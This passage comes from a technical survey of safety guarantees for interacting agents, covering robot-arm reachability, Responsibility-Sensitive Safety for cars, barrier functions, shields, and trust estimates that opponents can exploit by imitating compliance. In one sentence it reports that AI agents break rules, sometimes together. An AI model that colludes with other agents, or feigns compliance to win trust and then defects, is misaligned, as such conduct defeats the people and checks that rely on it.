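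The filter in all these tests assumes that both vehicles in a pair will cooperate. Choi and colleagues also describe a version that prepares for the neighbour's worst action, but do not test it.

### Robot arms that expect the worst of each other

Robot arms in a shared workspace are harder to keep apart than drones, because any part of one arm can hit any part of another. *NeHMO* (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2025) trains a neural network to estimate the pairwise safety value, which has 12 dimensions for two six-joint arms. Each arm plans a tenth of a second ahead, assuming that every other arm will make the move most dangerous to it. It accepts a plan only if the learned value for each pair stays above a small margin. The method requires perfect measurements of the other arms' positions but no information about their planned moves.

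*Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to robot arms whose task restricts their movements. Its system, HaMMAR, can keep a cup upright, for instance. The table gives the share of trials in which every arm reached its goal safely, arms collided, or neither happened.

| Test | Arms | Joints | Success | Collision | Neither |
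|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeHMO | 2 | 12 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| NeHMO | 3 | 18 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| NeHMO | 5 | 30 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| NeHMO, two different arms on crossing paths | 2 | 12 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| The same, with one arm reckless | 2 | 12 | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| HaMMAR, holding cups | 2 | 12 | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| HaMMAR, holding cups | 3 | 18 | 78% | 2% | 20% |
| HaMMAR, holding cups | 5 | 30 | 57% | 4% | 39% |

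HaMMAR also had no collisions when arms carried objects into a shared space, with a success rate of 85%. When the arms passed sticks through a narrow doorway, its collision rate was 1% and its success rate was 71%. A planner that controlled all five arms centrally, tested as a comparison for NeHMO, collided in 68% of trials.

The row with the reckless arm matters most here. That arm headed straight for its goal and ignored the other, though it wasn't trying to collide, and the collision rate rose from 6% to 39%. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, since the reckless arm could strike the other's fixed base. NeHMO did help, because two reckless arms collided every time. But a planner that assumes the worst of its neighbour should perform almost as well when the neighbour behaves badly, and NeHMO performed much worse. HaMMAR's tests include no reckless or hostile arm.

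Neither system has a formal guarantee, and a learned value can be close to useless with no obvious sign. When Chen, Kingston and Qureshi replaced their network with one trained by the original DeepReach method, two arms collided in 34% of trials, as often as arms that ignored each other.

### Adversaries that coordinate

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) test a learned solution of a joint game between one evader and two pursuers. The game has ten dimensions, with four state variables for the evader and three for each pursuer. They play in a walled square with a round obstacle in the middle. The evader can go twice as fast as the pursuers and turn slightly faster. It loses if a pursuer gets close enough or if it crashes.

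The method works backwards from the end of the game in short time intervals, using a separate network for each. To find good actions, it compares the values of the states reached by extreme actions, such as turning fully left or fully right. This avoids computing how the value changes in every direction, which neural networks often get wrong.

Feng and colleagues set two teams of pursuers against two evaders. One team used the learned joint policy. In the other, each pursuer planned separately to reduce its own distance to the evader.

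| | Standard evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuers planning separately | 36% caught | 0% caught |
| Pursuers with a joint policy | 88% caught | 42% caught |

The learned evader escaped two uncoordinated pursuers in all 50 trials but lost 42% of games against two that worked together. A perfect record against uncoordinated pursuers is therefore poor evidence of how an evader would do against coordinated ones. But the table does not isolate the effect of coordination, because the joint policy also came from a different planning method. It also does not show how many of the lost games a perfect evader could have won.

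The paper's more impressive figures come from problems without an adversary. In one, also ten-dimensional, two cooperating cars got past a stranded vehicle in 99.71% of 100,000 simulated runs. Another had 80 dimensions. The number of dimensions a method can handle is therefore weak evidence of how many adversaries it can withstand.

Coordination is useful to pursuers partly because it helps them surround an agent. *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (2011) considers pursuers in open space and uses their *convex hull*, the shape that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. An agent that is at least as fast as the pursuers can escape unless it is strictly inside this shape, because it can run in a straight line away from all of them. Enclosing an agent takes at least two pursuers on a line, three on a plane and four in three dimensions. Pursuers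 that all run directly at the agent may end up bunched behind it, leaving it outside the hull.

Coordinated pursuers can prevent this. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (2026) divides the hull into triangles, each with the evader and two neighbouring pursuers at its corners. The evader can leave only by crossing the line between two pursuers, at which point their triangle has zero area. The pursuers move so that a triangle with zero area never shrinks further. They keep the evader enclosed whatever speed and direction it chooses, and capture it in finite time.

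For vehicles, fewer attackers may be enough, because capture in the 2011 result requires a pursuer to reach the evader's exact position. On an open plane instead of the straight track, the same agent can run at right angles to the line between its two pursuers, and neither will ever reach it exactly. But a pursuer that steers about 19 degrees inward from the agent's direction gets within half a metre after 9 seconds, close enough for two cars to crash.

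A joint worst-case calculation accounts for collusion because it checks every combination of the adversaries' actions, including any they would choose if they had agreed on a plan. Pairwise calculations omit these combinations.

### When no action is safe against everyone

A designer could respond by treating every neighbour as part of a hostile coalition, but then there may be no safe action left. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has others ahead, behind and on both sides. If the one ahead brakes hard while the one behind accelerates and the other two swerve inwards, the driver cannot prevent a collision. Under a filter that required safety against all four, the car would be outside the safe set even in ordinary traffic, and the filter would have no basis for choosing one action over another.

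The robot arms show a milder version. Each arm plans for the worst case from each neighbour separately. Under NeHMO, the share of trials that ended with neither success nor a collision rose from 6% with two arms to 26% with five. When an arm finds no acceptable plan, it takes the most evasive action it can compute, but with several neighbours, evading one may mean moving towards another.

An intermediate assumption is that at most $k$ of the $n$ neighbours are hostile. With $k=2$ and $n=20$, there are 190 possible pairs of attackers, and for vehicles at constant speed each pair gives a six-dimensional problem with $10^{12}$ grid points. If the vehicles are identical, one calculation covers all the pairs. But the agent does not know which pair is hostile, so until the attackers reveal themselves, each action it takes must be safe against all 190, and the best escape from one pair may lead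 towards another.

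## What can be guaranteed if the others follow some rules?

Drivers on a busy motorway do not prepare for everything that the cars around them could physically do. They assume that the others will keep certain rules, such as not swerving into an occupied lane, and they keep the same rules themselves. This gives a guarantee of the form "if the others keep rule $A$, I keep constraint $B$". Computer scientists call this *assume-guarantee reasoning* and use it to prove large programs correct one component at a time. For agent $i$ in a constrained Markov game, it means that

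$$J_C^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\le d^i\quad\text{for every }\pi^{-i}\text{ that keeps rule }A .$$

If the other agents are assumed to follow a rule, a worst-case guarantee only has to cover the policies that the rule allows. It holds however hostile the agents are within the rule, but it does not cover an agent that breaks it.

In the crossing game, if the second vehicle obeys a sign that requires it to yield, the first vehicle can go every time, earn 3 and never collide. Without the sign, the first vehicle could guarantee itself only 0.3. But if the second vehicle ignores the sign and always goes while the first does the same, they collide at every crossing.

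### A safe following distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) applies this idea to self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to proving safety by miles driven. They put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require driving them again.

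RSS has five rules. A car must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or seize a right of way that others have not given it. It must take care where it cannot see far, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the first rule into a minimum distance:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

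Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time $\rho$, when it may still accelerate at up to $a$. The third term is its braking distance if it then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The last term is the distance the front car needs to stop if it brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking the rule allows for.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², $b_r=4$ m/s² and $b_f=8$ m/s². The distance is then $10+0.25+55.1-25=40.4$ metres. This distance depends heavily on the assumptions about the front car. The last column of the table shows how many five-metre cars could pass along one lane per hour at these distances.

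| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Required distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 3,530 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| It may stop dead | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the last assumption because it does not allow normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the braking values, since a driver cannot know how well the car ahead can brake.

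The proof that this distance is enough assumes the worst behaviour that the rule permits. If the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, so only those two moments need checking. Whenever the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car has to respond within $\rho$ and brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Induction over these episodes shows that the rear car never hits the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no collisions occur, and compiles the verified model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

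The rule protects even against a hostile driver, as long as that driver follows it. The car behind will not hit a fraudster who is already 40.4 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s². But a fraudster who swerves in five metres ahead and then brakes has broken the rule on cutting in. The car behind would need a gap of ten metres to avoid a collision, even if it braked just as hard half a second later without accelerating first.

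A wrong assumption about braking can also cause a crash. If the gap is only 15.4 metres and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a rear car that responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the rule allows hits it at a closing speed of nearly 12 m/s. The rule does leave some reserve, because $b_r$ is a comfortable rate of braking. If the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops about 2.6 metres short of the front car.

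RSS avoids the kind of conflict that trapped the agent between two pursuers. On a single-lane road, a car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each other car and obeys the lowest. These limits cannot contradict each other, because braking hard enough satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that they could conflict if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, since the car ahead might be braking at the same moment. The rule for following distance therefore makes the driver behind solely responsible for the gap, and does not protect the car in front if that driver is not looking.

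### Free of blame, but not of collisions

A car that follows every RSS rule can still crash, because other cars can box it in, as on the busy motorway described earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim only for a self-driving car that never *causes* an accident.

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), Hasuo (2022) explains how rules can guarantee that cars don't collide if all road users follow them. Each RSS rule pairs a condition that a car can check immediately, such as the following distance, with a *proper response*, such as braking. One proof shows that the response prevents a collision if it starts while the condition holds and the other road users act responsibly. A separate argument shows that the response is itself responsible, so others can rely on it. Any collision therefore means that somebody broke a rule, and Hasuo holds that person liable. He thinks it is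 unrealistic to expect accidents to end, because other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may not follow the rules.

The RSS guarantee covers only collisions for which the car is to blame, whereas the constraint in a Markov game usually counts every collision. Suppose every crash involves two cars and exactly one driver is at fault. The average driver is then at fault in half of their crashes, so a car that never causes a crash but avoids none of those that others cause would still have half as many crashes as the average driver. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* says that an RSS car "will never cause an accident" and predicts that such cars will be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the rate of human-driven cars. Both statements are about blame, so they don't imply that a passenger's risk will fall a thousandfold.

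The fifth rule narrows the difference by requiring a compliant car to make up for some of the mistakes of others, though it can do so only where there is room. Mobileye's web page on the model, *responsibility sensitive safety*, gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must veer into the next lane, even if that breaks the rules about lane markings, as long as it does not cause another collision.

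Each proof also covers only one situation, such as following another car in a single lane, and Hasuo notes that the number of situations is huge. He recommends using the rules as a safety filter. A complex controller, which may be a learned policy, drives while an RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simpler controller takes over and carries out the proper response.

### Splitting a duty between two robots

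When either of two agents could prevent a collision, a rule can divide the responsibility between them. RSS does this for cars that meet head-on. Both must brake, and the car driving against its lane's direction must brake harder.

For robots, engineers often divide the duty with a *control barrier function*, the continuous counterpart of the gradual filter described earlier. Let $h$ be the spare gap between two robots, meaning the distance beyond the minimum they must keep. The function limits how fast the spare gap may shrink, for example to $h$ metres per second. If the robots approach head-on at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, this requires

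$$v_1+v_2\le h .$$

With a spare gap of 1.5 metres, their speeds can total at most 1.5 m/s, and they have to slow down as the gap shrinks. Even if they always go as fast as allowed, the gap after $t$ seconds is $1.5e^{-t}$, which never reaches zero.

An equal split requires each robot to drive at no more than $h/2$, which it can do without knowing the other's plans. Suppose the first robot keeps its half while the second ignores the rule and drives at 1 m/s. The spare gap then shrinks at a rate of $h/2+1$, so that

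$$h(t)=3.5\,e^{-t/2}-2 ,$$

which reaches zero after about 1.1 seconds. The first robot has obeyed the rule throughout and is standing still by then.

To take full responsibility for avoiding a collision, the first robot must keep $v_1\le h-1$. It can start at 0.5 m/s, but it must stop within 0.4 seconds and then retreat at up to 1 m/s. This restores the guarantee only if the robot knows the other's top speed, can reverse at that speed and has free space behind it for as long as the other keeps approaching.

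An equal split may require more of a slow robot than it can do, even when both robots comply. Suppose two robots must together brake at 4 m/s², but one can manage only 1 m/s². An equal split would require 2 m/s² from each, twice that robot's limit. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting the shares. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, divide the duty in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits. If the other robot can brake at 3 m/s², it supplies three quarters of the braking. They prove that the group stays safe if every controller keeps its share.

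The robots must also agree on the shares. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) assumes that all robots know the shares in advance or communicate them. If two robots from different manufacturers were each programmed to supply a quarter of the necessary braking, half of it would be missing. A robot that cannot find an action within its limits brakes to a halt, and the paper warns that this may leave robots deadlocked.

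Another option is to make one robot in each pair fully responsible for avoiding a collision. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) chooses that robot by optimization, and *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction among cooperative agents. The optimization paper proves that the group never collides if each responsible robot assumes its neighbour accelerates towards it at least as hard as the neighbour really does. A careless neighbour is therefore harmless as long as the careful robot is responsible and able to avoid the collision, but if the careless robot is responsible, neither robot is protecting the pair.

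People settle such shares without being told. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) estimates the shares from recordings of real traffic. It measures an agent's responsibility by how far the agent departs from its preferred action to satisfy a shared safety constraint. The model chooses the departures $\delta_i$ that minimize $\sum_i\gamma_i\delta_i^2$, along with some smaller terms, while satisfying the constraint as far as possible. The higher the weight $\gamma_i$, the less agent $i$ gives way. If the two robots both want to drive at 1 m/s with a spare gap of 1.5 metres, they must slow down by 0.5 m/s in total. With weights of 1 and 4, the first slows by 0.4 m/s and the second by 0.1 m/s.

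Remy and colleagues let the model predict a range of possible shares of the effort of staying safe for each scene, because drivers in similar situations behave differently. A car that always relied on others to make half the effort would sometimes expect too much of them. The model describes how people divide this effort, but does not show how often somebody makes none at all.

A party that controls every robot can enforce a rule without trusting anyone else to follow it. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory that lets outside users run their own programs on its robots. The laboratory passes every command through barrier functions, which change it only as much as needed to prevent a collision. If a user submitted a program written to crash the robots into each other, the barrier functions would correct its commands.

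### Shields

A *shield* is a safety filter that engineers compute from a model of the task and a rule written in formal logic. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) applies shields to teams of learning agents. Its central shield checks each joint action before the agents carry it out. If the action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one, changing as few agents' choices as possible, and penalizes the agents whose actions it changed. In the crossing game, it would turn (Go, Go) into (Go, Yield) or (Yield, Go). This keeps the team safe even while it is learning.

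The computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also divide the space among several shields, each of which monitors only the agents currently in its part. Both versions still need a component that can overrule the agents during operation.

A decentralised shield gives each agent its own list of permitted actions that it can follow without communicating. If no agent may rely on the others, the lists can become very short. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with the same structure as the crossing game with collisions forbidden. Each vehicle can safely go only if the other yields, so neither list may contain Go. Both vehicles then yield forever and earn nothing.

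A compositional shield restores the lost options by using guarantees about how agents will act. If the second vehicle is guaranteed always to yield, the shield can let the first choose Go, and together they earn a reward of 4.

If two drivers each promise only to avoid a crash if the other does, they can crash without either breaking their promise. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this circularity by putting the agents in order and letting each rely only on the promises of those before it. In their example, ten cars drive in a line, and each of the nine controlled cars must keep a safe distance from the one in front. No car can do this if the car behind may ram it, because a damaged car stops and can no longer control its distance. Each car's shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit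 it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this.

Computing separate shields takes far less time than computing a central one. For a line of three cars with a reduced range of distances, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full range, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. But if one car's shield fails, the car in front of it can no longer rely on the assumption behind its own guarantee.

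Adalat and colleagues allow promises that rely on each other, but certify them all at once. The method works backwards:

1. It attaches a monitor to every promise, which registers when an agent has broken it.
2. It starts with all the states in which every promise still holds.
3. It deletes each state that has no suitable lists of permitted actions. The lists must be such that every combination of actions from them leads to another remaining state.
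4. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes.

If the initial state survives and the promises together imply the safety rule, the team is safe for as long as every agent chooses from its own list.

This approach was tested on six cooperative tasks. In three of them, shields that did not rely on other agents following rules could not meet the safety rule, because some agents would have had no permitted action left. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary decentralised shields.

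In one task, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal, so the shield lets it enter the doorways only if a contract commits the two holders to staying on their plates. If a holder breaks that promise after the runner has passed, the door closes and traps the runner, even though the runner took only allowed actions.

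A shield can prevent this only if it controls the holder. A shield intercepts commands before an agent carries them out, and another owner's agent does not send it any. In the crossing game, a shield installed only in the first vehicle can observe the second but cannot change its Go to Yield. It can only choose the first vehicle's action, so that vehicle is again limited to the short list of actions allowed to an agent that does not rely on others.

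*VACS* (2026) proposes compositional shields for teams of reasoning agents, and again builds each agent's shield assuming that the others respect theirs. To avoid restricting an agent unnecessarily, it also leaves out rules about any value to which that agent gives negligible weight. This is risky if the agent may be non-compliant, because an agent that gives negligible weight to privacy, for example, would have no privacy rule in its shield.

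### Dividing the penalty instead of the duty

SafeDiSTL, which Zheng, Singh and Mangharam tested on robots carrying a shared load, also divides a joint constraint among agents. It does so by splitting the penalty for breaking the constraint during training, but it gives no agent a duty to carry out afterwards.

Zheng and colleagues write the constraint in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language that gives the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a rule. The cost of an episode is its worst violation. Suppose the load overlaps an obstacle by 2 cm, 5 cm and 3 cm in three successive steps. The algorithm adds 2 to the cost at the first step, 3 at the second and nothing at the third, for a total of 5.

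It then works out how sensitive the worst violation is to each robot's action at the step in question, by differentiating through the simulated motion. If $z_i$ is the size of this sensitivity for robot $i$, that robot's share of the charge is

$$w_i=\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}.$$

Sensitivities of 3, 1 and 1 give shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. The shares always add up to the whole charge, so dividing it does not weaken the constraint.

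With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL kept the load clear of it in 82.0% of episodes, compared with 33.4% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three obstacles, the figure fell to 17.4%, slightly below MAPPO-Lagrangian's 21.2%. SafeDiSTL did better in a simulated road network where several regions send traffic through a shared centre. It completed 71.4% as many trips as a team trained without constraints, and the centre spent only 0.3% as much time above its limit. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced congestion about as much but completed fewer than half as many trips as the unconstrained team.

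These are good results for cooperative teams, although 17.4% is far from a guarantee. They don't protect against a saboteur, because nothing checks the robots' actions after training. Sabotage during training could also distort the shares. The sensitivity gives only a size, not a direction, so a robot that pushed the load away from an obstacle could be penalized as much as the one that pushed it toward the obstacle.

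### The case for rules and the case against

The main argument for rules is that shared space is barely usable without them. A lane in which any car might stop instantly carries about two thirds as many cars as one in which cars follow the 8 m/s² rule, and vehicles that can't rely on others to follow any rules never enter the crossing. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The permission matters as much as the obligation because it lets a car move before it has ruled out every possible attack.

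Rules also make it clearer who is liable. Hasuo argues that manufacturers now face unpredictable claims, which may discourage them from deploying self-driving cars, and that agreed rules would show where their responsibility ends.

The argument against relying on rules is that one rule-breaker can be enough to defeat them. If 1% of drivers ignore a rule and a car depends on 200 different drivers in a day, the chance that all 200 follow it is about 13%. Most breaches do no harm, but the guarantee no longer applies once one occurs.

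Drivers break the rules often enough to matter. If everyone who follows the RSS rules avoids collisions, then every collision between cars shows that somebody broke a rule or that an assumption, such as the braking limit, was false. Most tailgating ends without a crash, so the rate of one fatal accident per million hours of driving greatly understates how often rules are broken. METR and Redwood Research found that AI agents break rules too, sometimes together, and the tests with a reckless robot arm showed that a single breach can have serious consequences.

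How fragile a rule is depends on what it assumes. On a dry road, 8 m/s² is close to the hardest braking that ordinary tyres allow, so even a hostile driver could not easily brake much harder. Nothing physical enforces the promise to stay on a pressure plate, so a holder can break it at any moment. Before going through the door, the runner needs to know whether the holder will stay.

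## Can an agent find out whether another will comply and stay safe meanwhile?

The runner can seldom be certain that the holder will stay on the plate, but it may have a rough estimate of how likely that is. An agent that uses this estimate can be less cautious than the worst case requires, but its safety then depends on where the estimate comes from and what happens if the estimate is wrong.

### Safe equilibrium

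Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, builds this doubt into the definition of an equilibrium. Each of two players is hostile with a stated probability $\varepsilon_i$, so player $i$'s strategy is the mixture

$$\sigma_i=\varepsilon_i\,\tau_i+(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\rho_i .$$

The hostile part $\tau_i$ minimizes the other player's payoff, and the rational part $\rho_i$ is a best response to the other player's whole mixture. A designer programming the first player would normally set $\varepsilon_1=0$. If $\varepsilon_2$ is also 0, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If $\varepsilon_2$ is 1, the first player maximizes its worst-case payoff.

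A safe equilibrium always exists. The proof treats each player's two parts as separate players. This gives an ordinary four-player game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any fixed probabilities below 1, just as finding a Nash equilibrium is.

One of Ganzfried's examples is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. The first driver can keep to this policy as long as the probability that the second is hostile is at most 0.1. Above that, the first driver should swerve every time, because a hostile driver always goes straight and the risk of a crash outweighs the possible gain.

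Suppose a rule requires the second vehicle in the crossing game to yield, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it ignores the rule and always goes. If the first vehicle goes with probability $p$, they collide with probability $p\varepsilon$. The first vehicle must therefore hold $p$ to at most $0.1/\varepsilon$ to keep the collision probability within the limit of 0.1. It may always go if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1, but only 20% of the time if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. This limits only the average collision probability over all partners, as with the one hostile vehicle in 20 described earlier.

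Ganzfried's definition would not produce this limit by itself, because it includes payoffs but no constraints, and the payoff for a collision in the crossing game is no lower than for a standoff. The designer has to add the constraint separately or give collisions a large negative payoff, as Chicken does. The version for more than two players also assumes that opponents turn hostile independently, so it does not cover opponents that conspire.

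### Confidence in a model of the other agent

Ganzfried leaves the choice of $\varepsilon$ to the designer. A robot that can watch the other agent may be able to work out for itself how far to trust its expectations. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model of how people move. A person in state $s$ takes action $u$ with probability

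$$P(u\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(s,u')}},$$

where $Q$ scores how well the action serves the goal that the robot thinks the person has. If $\beta$ is high, the person nearly always takes the best action, and if it is zero, the person moves at random. Researchers usually interpreted $\beta$ as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about seems irrational to the robot, but only because the model is incomplete.

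The robot considers about ten values of $\beta$ and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person moves. Its confidence can fall much faster than it rises. Suppose the robot considers only $\beta=10$ and $\beta=0.05$, starts by thinking them equally likely, and scores a sideways step one point lower than a step towards the goal. One step towards the goal raises the probability of $\beta=10$ from 50% to 66%, while one sideways step lowers it from 50% to about 0.01%. After the sideways step, the robot expects that the person could go almost anywhere, so it keeps its distance.

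Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a quadcopter flying among them. When people walked around a spill, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance if it adjusted its confidence in its model of how people move. With its confidence fixed high or low, it came closer to people and took longer. The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, which fits the model's assumption that people don't react to it.

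The robot rejects plans whose estimated collision probability is above 1%, but the estimate covers only the riskiest moment of a plan. A plan with a 1% risk at each of ten moments passes, although its total risk could be as high as 10%. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to correct such errors. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, therefore promise a chosen level of safety only "to a good approximation".

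Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) later made these predictions faster in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* by running them on a graphics processor. Their method updates the predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times as fast as equivalent methods on an ordinary processor, so a person walking at 1 m/s moves only 8 mm between updates. The speed also lets the robot track several people at once.

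Confidence in a model of the other agent can also determine which actions a safety filter guards against. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) model a human driver as either leading or following the robot car. Their filter ignores future paths with a probability below 0.001 and computes the safe set against the range of steering and acceleration in the remaining paths. If the driver stops fitting the model, all paths become about equally likely, and the filter again guards against everything the human's car can physically do.

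In a simulated roundabout, this lowered the rate at which the filter overrode the planner from 23.3 to 4.7 when the driver fitted the model. With a distracted driver who did not fit it, the rate hardly changed (41.7 compared with 42.1). The robot car had no collisions in 20 runs with each kind of driver, which shows only that the collision rate for each is below about 15%. A version that always treated its model as correct collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs.

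*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) lets the designer set the range instead. The robot predicts a person's actions and prepares for the worst sequence whose squared distance from that prediction is at most $\lambda$. It first solves a simplified game with linear motion and quadratic costs. It then tries random changes to both sides' plans, mostly keeping those that make the person's plan more harmful or the robot's plan better. In simulations, a larger $\lambda$ led to fewer collisions and longer trips.

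In another test of the method, 24 people walked around a room to build a Lego tower while a small drone circled it. The drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often than one that relied on repeated linear-quadratic approximations, and it completed about as many laps. The builders were busy and unpredictable, but they were not trying to hit the drone. The random search may also miss the worst plan in the time available, and $\lambda$ does not grow when a person strays beyond it.

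### Planning for what the agent will learn

A filter that adapts to evidence may adapt too late. In the chase, a runner three cells from the refuge with a gap of 2 is safe from a pursuer that moves one cell per step. Suppose the pursuer has always moved at that speed but now moves two cells. The runner corrects its belief immediately, but by then it is two cells from the refuge with a gap of 1, and the pursuer catches it on the next step.

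Tian and colleagues' filter has this weakness because it computes safety as if its current belief would last. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, include the learning in the calculation. Their state has two parts, the physical situation $s$ and the agent's belief $\mu$ about what type of opponent it faces. Leaving out disturbances and the goal of reaching a destination, the safety value satisfies

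$$V(s,\mu)=\min\Big\{g(s),\;\max_a\min_{b\in B(s,\mu)}V\big(f(s,a,b),\,\mu'\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mu'$ is the agent's belief after it observes the opponent's action $b$. The set $B(s,\mu)$ contains the actions of every opponent type to which the agent assigns at least a threshold probability, such as 20%. A type below the threshold is left out until its probability recovers, and the calculation accounts for how long that takes.

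Both sides can now gain by influencing what the agent believes about the other. In one simulated run, a car did not know whether the person crossing the road was on foot or on a Segway, which can move faster. The adversarial person alternated between the two ways of moving to hide which it was. The car steered left, which drew the person into a move that showed they were on foot, and the car then passed safely in front of them.

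The guarantee relies on the *inference hypothesis* that the opponent never takes an action that only types below the threshold could take. Hu and colleagues compared their policy with one that always guards against every type. They ran 1,000 simulations for each entry in the table, which shows the share that ended in failure.

| | Opponent satisfies the hypothesis | Opponent violates it |
|---|---|---|
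| Deception Game, 5 variables | 0% | 3.3% |
| Guarding against every type, 5 variables | 0% | 0% |
| Deception Game, 18 variables | 5.7% | 36.4% |
| Guarding against every type, 18 variables | 22.3% | 8.1% |

With five variables, the equation can be solved accurately on a grid. When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game policy completed the task in 4.7 seconds and the cautious policy took 6.3 seconds. With 18 variables, Hu and colleagues had to train neural networks, which come with no guarantee. The cautious policy was then so slow that it crashed or ran out of time in about 84% of runs against these opponents. But it was still much safer than the Deception Game policy against an opponent that violated the hypothesis.

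### Imitating compliance

The crossing game shows how an opponent can exploit such a threshold. Suppose the second vehicle is equally likely to be compliant, in which case it always yields, or a rule-breaker that has so far yielded half the time. The first vehicle watches it at other crossings. After $n$ yields in a row, the probability that it is a rule-breaker is

$$\frac{0.5^n}{1+0.5^n}.$$

The last column of the table shows how often the first vehicle may then go if it assumes that a rule-breaker would go every time from now on.

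| Yields observed | Probability of a rule-breaker | Highest permitted $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6% | 1 |

Four observations are enough to justify going every time, unless a rule-breaker imitates compliance until it matters. In that case both types yield every time, so the probability that the other vehicle is compliant stays at 50% however often it yields, and the first vehicle is never allowed to go more than 20% of the time.

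The first vehicle applies Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, but its prior includes different kinds of rule-breaker. If the prior leaves out imitators, the vehicle will trust an imitator completely after it yields four times. If the prior is 50% for a compliant vehicle, 25% for a rule-breaker that yields half the time and 25% for an imitator, a long record of yielding raises the probability of an imitator to 33%.

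With a threshold of 20%, the Deception Game would stop guarding against the rule-breaker in the table after the third yield. If the second vehicle then drove on instead of yielding, its action would violate the inference hypothesis. The guarantee therefore covers an opponent that keeps the agent uncertain, but not one that has already convinced the agent it will yield.

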